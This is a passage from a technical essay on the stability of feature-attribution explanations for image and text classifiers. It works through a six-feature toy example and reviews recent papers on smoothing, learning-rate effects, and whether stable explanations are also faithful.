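This improves a lower bound on the stability rate, but not necessarily the rate itself. For the six-feature classifier from the earlier example, the explanation $\{a,b\}$ has a total of 5, so $\gamma = 5$. At radius 2, each hidden feature appears in 4 of the 11 additions, and the absolute values of the hidden weights add up to 8, so $Q = 32/11$, or about 2.9. The theorem guarantees a rate of at least 0.42, while the true rate is 0.91. Smoothing with $\lambda = 0.5$ raises the guaranteed rate to 0.71 if the margin stays at 5.

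But averaging the total over copies that keep half the features halves every total, including the explanation's, so the margin falls from 5 to 2.5. No total changes sign, so every masked input keeps its class and the true rate remains 0.91. With the smaller margin, the guaranteed rate is 0.42 again. Because the theorem holds $\gamma$ fixed, it implies an improvement that this classifier doesn't have.

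Jin and colleagues' printed formula for $Q$ also omits sets that mix visible and hidden features. For example, if a classifier recognises a turtle only when the head and the shell are both visible, and an explanation shows only the head, then adding the shell changes the label. Yet the printed $Q$ is 0, which would guarantee a stability rate of 1. Counting every set that is not wholly inside the explanation fixes the proof. The factor $\lambda$ remains because each of these sets contains at least one feature.

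When features interact, smoothing can affect whether adding features changes the label, because it shrinks the weights of larger sets more. Suppose a positive output means "turtle", the visible head contributes 0.4, and sand and water contribute −0.6 if both are added. The label changes, because $0.4 - 0.6$ is negative. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the contributions become 0.2 and −0.15, and the label stays the same. Smoothing can also cause a change. If the explanation relies on a pair worth 0.6 and one added patch contributes −0.4, the label stays the same without smoothing, but with it the contributions become 0.15 and −0.2, and the label changes. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether smoothing will help a given network, and the case for it rests on the measured rates.

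### Smoothing the attribution map

Instead of smoothing the classifier's predictions, one can smooth the explanation. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an image 100 times and compute a new attribution each time. For each pixel, they record whether it falls in the top $K$% of the map. If it lands on the same side of the cut-off often enough, they certify it as robustly important or robustly unimportant, and otherwise they leave it grey. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.15$ and a required probability of $p = 0.75$, the certificate holds for every change to the image up to a distance of

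$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

This distance is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.10 spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values alters each by less than a tenth of one brightness level. The random shifts of 8 levels that Ghorbani and colleagues used correspond to a distance of about 12, more than a hundred times as large.

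Anani and colleagues compared twelve methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. At input resolution, RISE had the most certified pixels. RISE scores a region by the average output over the random masks that leave it visible. LRP, which passes the output backwards through the network layer by layer, came second. The other methods that pass signals backwards, including gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients, had almost no certified pixels. All the methods explained the same networks under the same kind of noise, so the choice of method affects stability even when the model stays fixed.

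RISE's result also fits the theory of removal-based methods. If masks keep each feature with probability one half and RISE averages over every possible mask, a feature's RISE score equals the overall average output plus half its Banzhaf value. RISE and the Banzhaf value then rank features identically, and the Banzhaf value has the tight bound derived above. RISE may also avoid LIME's sampling problem if the software reuses the same random masks for every noisy copy. LIME and SHAP were not among the twelve methods tested, so the test can't confirm this.

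### Training a less curved model

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, May 2026) proposes a remedy that requires only a larger learning rate. It relies on a known property of gradient descent. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature $c$ with respect to a weight, a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the weight's distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta c$. The weight settles only if $c < 2/\eta$, so a larger learning rate rules out sharper minima.

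A higher learning rate limits curvature with respect to the weights, whereas gradient saliency depends on curvature with respect to the input. The two are related because the first layer multiplies weights by inputs, so a small change to the input has the same effect as some small change to those weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that a higher learning rate lowers the expected input curvature, but only when training is close to convergence and under a further assumption about how the signals in each layer change with the learning rate.

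To measure sensitivity, they searched for the small image change that turned the gradient map furthest, with a penalty for changing the output. They rescaled every map to length 1, so a network can't look steadier merely because its gradients are smaller. The scale runs from 0 to about 2. These are the results on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| Training | ResNet50 sensitivity | ResNet50 accuracy | ViT sensitivity | ViT accuracy |
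|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 77% | 0.11 | 67% |
| Larger learning rate | 0.10 | 83% | 0.07 | 73% |
| Penalty on the gradient | 0.11 | 84% | 0.08 | 74% |
| Training on adversarial images | 0.21 | 78% | 0.08 | 68% |
| Smoother activation functions from the start | 0.10 | 75% | 0.07 | 63% |
| Smoother activation functions after training | 0.00 | 10% | 0.06 | 59% |

Ignoring the penalty, a sensitivity of 0.61 means that the search could turn ResNet50's map by about 36 degrees, and 0.10 means about 6 degrees. The larger learning rate achieved this without adding training time, whereas penalising the gradient made training about four times slower. Replacing ReLU with a smoother function after training gave ResNet50 a perfect sensitivity of 0.00, but its accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

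The improvement may be smaller for a well-tuned network. The larger learning rate also raised accuracy by six percentage points on both networks, which suggests that the ordinary rate was too low. All the networks started from random weights on a small dataset, so the effect on large pretrained models is unknown. Results also varied greatly between images, with a spread of ±0.5 around the ordinary ResNet50's average of 0.61.

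A larger learning rate often doesn't make attention maps more robust, and it can make them less so. A softmax forces the attention weights to add up to 1, and training with a larger learning rate allows them to concentrate on fewer tokens. The map can change more when its weights are concentrated. If all the weight shifts from one token to another, the map changes by a distance of 1.41, compared with 0.28 for a shift from 60/40 to 40/60. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function that doesn't force the weights to add up to 1, the larger learning rate made attention maps more robust too. The benefit depended heavily on which function they chose, and the replacement prevents reuse of a transformer's pretrained weights.

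## Does a more stable explanation mean a better one?

A more stable explanation is not necessarily a better one. An explanation can keep the same label through every small addition of features even when that label is wrong. An explanation that shows what the classifier used can also be unstable, because the classifier is nearly tied between labels. Checking consistency alongside stability removes the worst cases. There is little evidence on whether stability and faithfulness go together, and the strength of the link depends heavily on how one measures them.

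### The argument for stability

Xue and colleagues argue that if an explanation is stable, its features are enough to explain the prediction and remain enough when more of the input is visible. A user can then add context without losing trust in the explanation. In one of their examples, a classifier labels a chest X-ray as pneumonia, but adding a single 28-by-28-pixel patch to the explanation significantly changes the classifier's confidence. A radiologist would then have reason to doubt that the highlighted patches account for the diagnosis.

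Jin and colleagues start from a similar intuition, that adding features to a high-quality explanation should not change the prediction much. If this is right, instability counts against an explanation, but a stable explanation may still be poor. Using stability rate to rank attribution methods by quality requires the further assumption that stable explanations are good.

### Stable explanations of the wrong label

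The six-feature classifier from earlier, with weights $a=3$, $b=2$, $c=-3$, $d=-3$, $e=1$ and $g=1$, shows how the second claim can fail. The full input's total of 1 is above zero, so it gets class A. These are the stability rates of four explanations with two features each:

| Explanation | Class on its own | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | A | 1 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
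| a and e | A | 1 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| c and d | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| a and c | B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The most stable explanation is $\{c, d\}$, the two features that count most against class A. Their total is −6, and adding up to three features never brings it above zero. This explanation is about as bad as possible at showing why the input is in class A, but a method could easily select it. Gradient saliency, for example, ignores signs, so $a$, $c$ and $d$ tie for first place, and the software might keep $c$ and $d$.

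Similarly, if an explanation of the turtle photograph consisted of 49 patches of open water, the classifier might predict "coral reef" and keep predicting it after two or three more patches appeared.

The stability rate misses this because it compares each prediction with the one for the explanation alone. One remedy is to compare with the prediction for the full input instead:

$$\Pr_{\alpha' \sim \Delta_r(\alpha)}\big[f(x \odot \alpha') \cong f(x)\big]$$

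For a consistent explanation, this equals the ordinary stability rate, so $\{a, b\}$ keeps its 0.91 at radius 2. For $\{c, d\}$, it is 0. The change requires one extra run of the classifier, on the full input. Jin and colleagues do not report how often each method's explanations are consistent, so we can't tell how much of each method's stability rate comes from explanations that stably produce the wrong label.

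Xue and colleagues' strict form of stability, which puts no limit on the number of added features, also excludes $\{c, d\}$. They show that an explanation is stable in this sense if it meets two limited conditions. Its label must stay the same when up to $r$ features are added, and the full input must have that same label when up to $r$ features outside the explanation are removed. Together these conditions cover every possible addition once $r$ reaches half the number of hidden features. In the example, $r = 2$ is enough, and $\{c, d\}$ fails the second condition even with no features removed, because the full input has a different label. For an image with 147 hidden patches, $r$ would have to be 74, far more than the certificates for smoothed classifiers can guarantee.

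Even stability and consistency together don't identify the most important features. The explanations $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, e\}$ are both consistent and have the same stability rate at every radius, although $b$ has twice the weight of $e$. Adding $c$ and $d$ overturns either explanation, but only if both features are added.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) sorts measures of faithfulness by whether they detect important features that an explanation omits, unimportant ones that it includes, or both. The stability rate can detect an omitted feature if revealing it changes the label. It is much worse at detecting an unimportant feature that the explanation includes.

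Explanation size also affects stability. An explanation that keeps every feature is trivially always stable, but size matters for smaller explanations too. The four supporting features $\{a, b, e, g\}$ are hard stable at radius 2, while $\{a, b\}$ is not, because the larger set has a bigger margin and leaves fewer features to add. If one method kept four features and another kept two, the difference in size alone could account for a gap in their stability rates.

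### Faithful explanations that are unstable

No consistent pair of features in the example is hard stable at radius 2. A consistent pair can't contain $c$ or $d$, and adding both to any pair without them brings the total below zero. This is due to the input, not the attribution method. The full input has a total of only 1, so it is close to the boundary between the classes, and the evidence against class A is nearly as strong as the evidence for it.

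A reader would arguably learn more about this close decision from the pair $\{a, c\}$ than from $\{a, b\}$, because $\{a, c\}$ includes one of the strongest features on each side. But its stability rate at radius 2 is only 0.45. Explanations that show conflicting evidence will often be unstable because their own totals are close to zero.

Interactions between features can have the same effect. Suppose a sentiment classifier correctly labels the invented tweet "I can't say I wasn't impressed" as positive. It also labels the one-word explanation "impressed" as positive. Adding either "can't" or "wasn't" would probably change the label to negative, and adding both would change it back. No other single word explains the prediction better, so the instability comes from how double negatives work. A three-word explanation would avoid the problem, which is a reason to let explanations vary in size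 when explaining one prediction rather than comparing methods.

A changed label can therefore mean different things. Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, proposes a way to separate them, which compares two versions of an input while gradually revealing both. For the turtle, one version could be the full photograph and the other the same photograph without the three patches that changed the label to "coral reef". At each stage $t$, the method records the difference $r(t)$ between the classifier's "turtle" scores for the two versions. It then compares this with the final difference $d$, when both versions are fully revealed:

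- If $d$ is negligible, any earlier difference counts as *fragility*. The three patches affect the prediction only while much of the picture is missing.
- If $d$ is substantial and $r(t)$ has the same sign, the difference counts as *evidence*. The patches lower the score for "turtle" in the full photograph too.
- If $d$ is substantial and $r(t)$ has the opposite sign, the difference counts as *contradiction*.

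In the six-feature example, adding $c$ and $d$ lowers the total by 6 whether or not the other features are visible, so the label change reflects real evidence against class A. Nobody has published this comparison for the turtle.

You tested the method on 72 image classifiers, using photographs with different backgrounds behind the same object. Among cases with nearly equal total responses, the largest of the three components matched the classifier's independently measured behaviour 96.4% of the time. The size of the response alone matched it 35.0% of the time, about the same as guessing among three options. Changing only how the pictures were revealed increased the total response by nearly 80%. The evidence component barely changed, while fragility more than quadrupled. You measured score changes, not label changes, but the result suggests that some of the label changes in a stability test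 may depend on the masking. The fragility component doesn't distinguish the effect of unfamiliar masked inputs from closeness to a decision boundary.

### Do stability and faithfulness go together?

The best-known warning against trusting stable attribution maps came in 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues introduced sanity checks for saliency methods. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) recounts that these checks showed the methods can be insensitive to the model's parameters or to the labels. A *parameter-randomisation test* replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and computes the attribution map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't reflect what the network learned, however stable it is.

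The weight randomisation test is more useful for rejecting methods than for approving them. Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, point out that a method can react to randomised weights without reflecting the model's behaviour correctly. For example, a method that filled the map with arbitrary numbers computed from the weights would change completely when the weights did.

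Later tests also have problems. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes a benchmark that removed the highest-scoring pixels and retrained the model, on which several attribution methods did little better than random rankings. Later work found that replacing the removed pixels with a fixed value can distort such results. When tests remove features without retraining, the results also depend on the size of the removed regions, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the predicted class or the correct one.

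Xu-Darme and colleagues measured stability and faithfulness on the same maps. They used a ResNet50, 50 photographs and seven methods, including gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. They also added two deliberately useless maps, one that was uniform except in a corner and one that was always a blob in the centre. Both scored perfectly on the local Lipschitz estimate, a measure of stability, because neither changes when the image does.

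For the seven real methods, they correlated the ranking by the local Lipschitz estimate with the rankings by six measures of faithfulness:

| Measure of faithfulness | Correlation with stability ranking | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output for nearby images | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| The same, relative to the change in output | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Average gain after masking unimportant pixels | 0.57 | 0.18 |
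| How often that masking raises the output | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Average drop after that masking | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Deleting important pixels | 0.04 | 0.94 |

The average correlation is 0.49, but the first two measures ranked the methods identically, and counting that ranking only once lowers the average to 0.43. With only seven methods, correlations of that size can easily arise by chance. The two strong correlations involve measures that, like the stability measure, use small changes to the image. The measures that black out large areas correlate much more weakly with stability. Stability was, if anything, negatively correlated with how well the maps matched where people looked in the photographs (−0.29 and −0.50, neither significant).

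The nearly constant map also ranked first on average drop, a faithfulness measure. Average drop masks the pixels with low scores and checks how much the output falls. A map that scores nearly every pixel highly leaves almost nothing to mask, so the output barely falls, just as it would if every feature were kept. Useless explanations can therefore score well on some faithfulness measures as well as on stability measures.

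Xu-Darme and colleagues propose a measure on which the useless maps can't get the best score. It treats the attribution scores as slopes and uses them to make two predictions of the classifier's output halfway between the original image and an altered one, one starting from each image. The explanations count as stable if the two predictions agree. Suppose the output rises steadily from 1 at the original image to 2 at the altered one. Correct slopes predict 1.5 from both images, whereas a map of zeros predicts 1 from the original and 2 from the altered image.

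The new measure ranked both useless maps last and put the seven real methods in the same order as the first two measures in the table. This agreement is less impressive than it seems, because it arises partly from all three measures testing faithfulness, meaning whether the scores predict the output near the image.

Measuring the two properties separately leaves the question of how to combine them. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) gives each explanation a trust score

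$$T(x) = \alpha R(x) + \beta F(x), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

where $R$ measures how little the attribution changes under random noise and $F$ measures fidelity to the model. With equal weights, a perfectly stable explanation with no fidelity scores 0.5, the same as one that is mediocre on both. The formula for $R$ makes this worse. Some attributions consist entirely of zeros, which would lead to a division by zero, so the framework adds a tiny constant to every score before rescaling. An all-zero attribution then becomes a uniform one. If it stays all-zero under noise, it gets a perfect robustness score. Taking the lower of $R$ and $F$ would prevent stability from making up for a lack of fidelity.

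There may also be no single notion of faithfulness that stability could track. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the choice of criterion must be justified by the explanation's purpose and the rules that govern it. Its case study is the notice a lender sends to a rejected applicant. If class A means "approve", someone might reasonably ask what counted most against an applicant who was barely approved. The answer would be $c$ and $d$, even though that pair explained the approval badly.

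### Does steadiness cost faithfulness?

Smoothing an attribution often makes it steadier without making it less faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports results by Yeh and colleagues, who measure faithfulness by *infidelity*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input, $I^\top\phi$ is the change in output that the attribution $\phi$ predicts, and the remaining term is the actual change in output. Yeh and colleagues found that averaging an attribution over nearby inputs lowers its maximum sensitivity and, under certain conditions, does not increase infidelity. In experiments, averaging often lowered both.

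The function $f(x) = x + 0.02\sin(100x)$ from the previous section shows why the size of $I$ matters. Its derivative is 3 at $x = 0.628$ but averages 1 over one full period of the sine term.

| Decrease in $x$ | Actual decrease in output | Predicted by the derivative | Predicted by the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.088 | 0.300 | 0.100 |

The plain derivative is more faithful than the average for tiny changes but far less faithful for larger ones. Removing a whole patch or word is a large change, so the steadier, averaged score may well be better for most users of attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reaches a similar conclusion in its taxonomy, where the real conflict is between fidelity at a single point and fidelity averaged over the area around it.

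However, a more stable explanation is not guaranteed to be a better one. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model already gives robust explanations. For other models, they show that combining the model with a smoothing kernel makes its explanations strictly more robust. But the kernel changes the function being explained. *φ-Table* (2025) cites their work to support its warning that smoothing or robust training can reduce sensitivity without necessarily preserving faithfulness.

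Stability across retrained models conflicts with faithfulness more directly. If a turtle's shell and flippers are equally good clues and a network relies more on one or the other by chance, a ranking that always puts the shell first is perfectly stable but wrong for about half the networks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in this symmetric case no stable ranking can agree with the models' own attributions more than half the time.

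It also claims that a fixed ranking of $m$ such features has an average rank correlation of $-1/(m-1)$ with the models' rankings. This seems to be a mistake. With two features, the fixed ranking matches half of the models and reverses the other half, so the average correlation is 0, while the formula gives −1. The main result doesn't depend on this claim. The main result also doesn't apply to adding patches for a single trained network, because the model stays the same.

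### What a gap between methods supports

On images, the higher stability rates of LIME and SHAP indicate that, for the classifiers tested, adding more patches to the top 49 from LIME or SHAP changes the label less often than adding them to the top 49 from Integrated Gradients or MFABA. If LIME and SHAP explanations were also consistent more often, that would be reasonable evidence that the two methods are better at finding patches sufficient for the prediction, but not that they rank those patches correctly.

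The result may not carry over to other classifiers. Xue and colleagues stress that stability guarantees make sense only for a specific combination of model and explanation method, and *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) takes the same position. In tests with altered images, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar found a gap of 0.21 between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, compared with at most 0.09 between networks for the same method. They conclude that users gain more from choosing the right method than from switching networks. That may be true for stability, but they also acknowledge that a perfectly stable method can consistently highlight irrelevant features, so the gap doesn't show which method identifies the relevant ones.

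Beating a random selection shows even less, because the 49 central patches would probably beat it too. A harder baseline, borrowed from the parameter-randomisation test, would be to compute explanations with an untrained copy of the network and measure their stability rates on the trained one. If these explanations did nearly as well as the ordinary ones, the advantage over random patches would come from the picture and the method rather than from anything the network had learned.

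The lack of a clear gap on RoBERTa is weak evidence that the methods explain tweets equally well, because explanations with the same stability rate can contain features of very different importance, as $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, e\}$ do. At most, the result suggests that choosing between these methods matters little to someone who only wants the label to hold.

You's controlled experiments suggest a more direct way to test whether more stable explanations are better. The experiments used image classifiers trained on scenes in which wall colour was correlated with object shape. Reversing the correlation at test time showed how much each classifier relied on the wall, without using any attribution. One could compute stability rates for the same classifiers and check whether the more stable explanations are the ones that highlight the wall when the classifier relies on it.

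### How defenders of stability can reply

Defenders of stability can accept all of these examples and treat stability as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, say that explanations must be both faithful and stable. The six-feature classifier is awkward for this view if an explanation must contain exactly two features, since no consistent pair is hard stable at radius 2. It is much less awkward if the explanation can include more features. The smallest consistent explanation that is hard stable at that radius is $\{a, b, e, g\}$, which is two-thirds of the input. Needing that many features is useful information for the user, because it shows that the prediction was a close call.

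*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones. Without robustness, conflicting interpretations may fit the same behaviour, whereas findings that recur across robust and faithful interpretations are more likely to be right. This is plausible when the interpretations come from methods that fail in different ways. Agreement between LIME and SHAP is weaker evidence, because both methods and the stability test depend on how the classifier's output changes when parts of the input are masked.

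Stability matters to the radiologist mainly if she uses the explanation to predict what the classifier would do with other images, such as one in which the tissue around the highlighted patches looks different. A different reply is that users need stability for its own sake because they add context. On this view, an explanation is of little use if it no longer holds once she looks at the surrounding tissue. But the classifier has already processed the whole image, so its prediction doesn't change when she looks at more of it, and she doesn't usually run the classifier again on a partly masked X-ray.

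The usual stability rate also gives little weight to the context she would add. If an explanation is a 7 by 7 block of patches that doesn't reach the edge of the image, 28 hidden patches touch its sides. Only 378 of the 10,731 possible pairs of hidden patches are made up of those 28. Even if adding any one or two of them changed the label, the stability rate at radius 2 could still be 0.96. A test meant for this user should draw the added patches from the area around the explanation.
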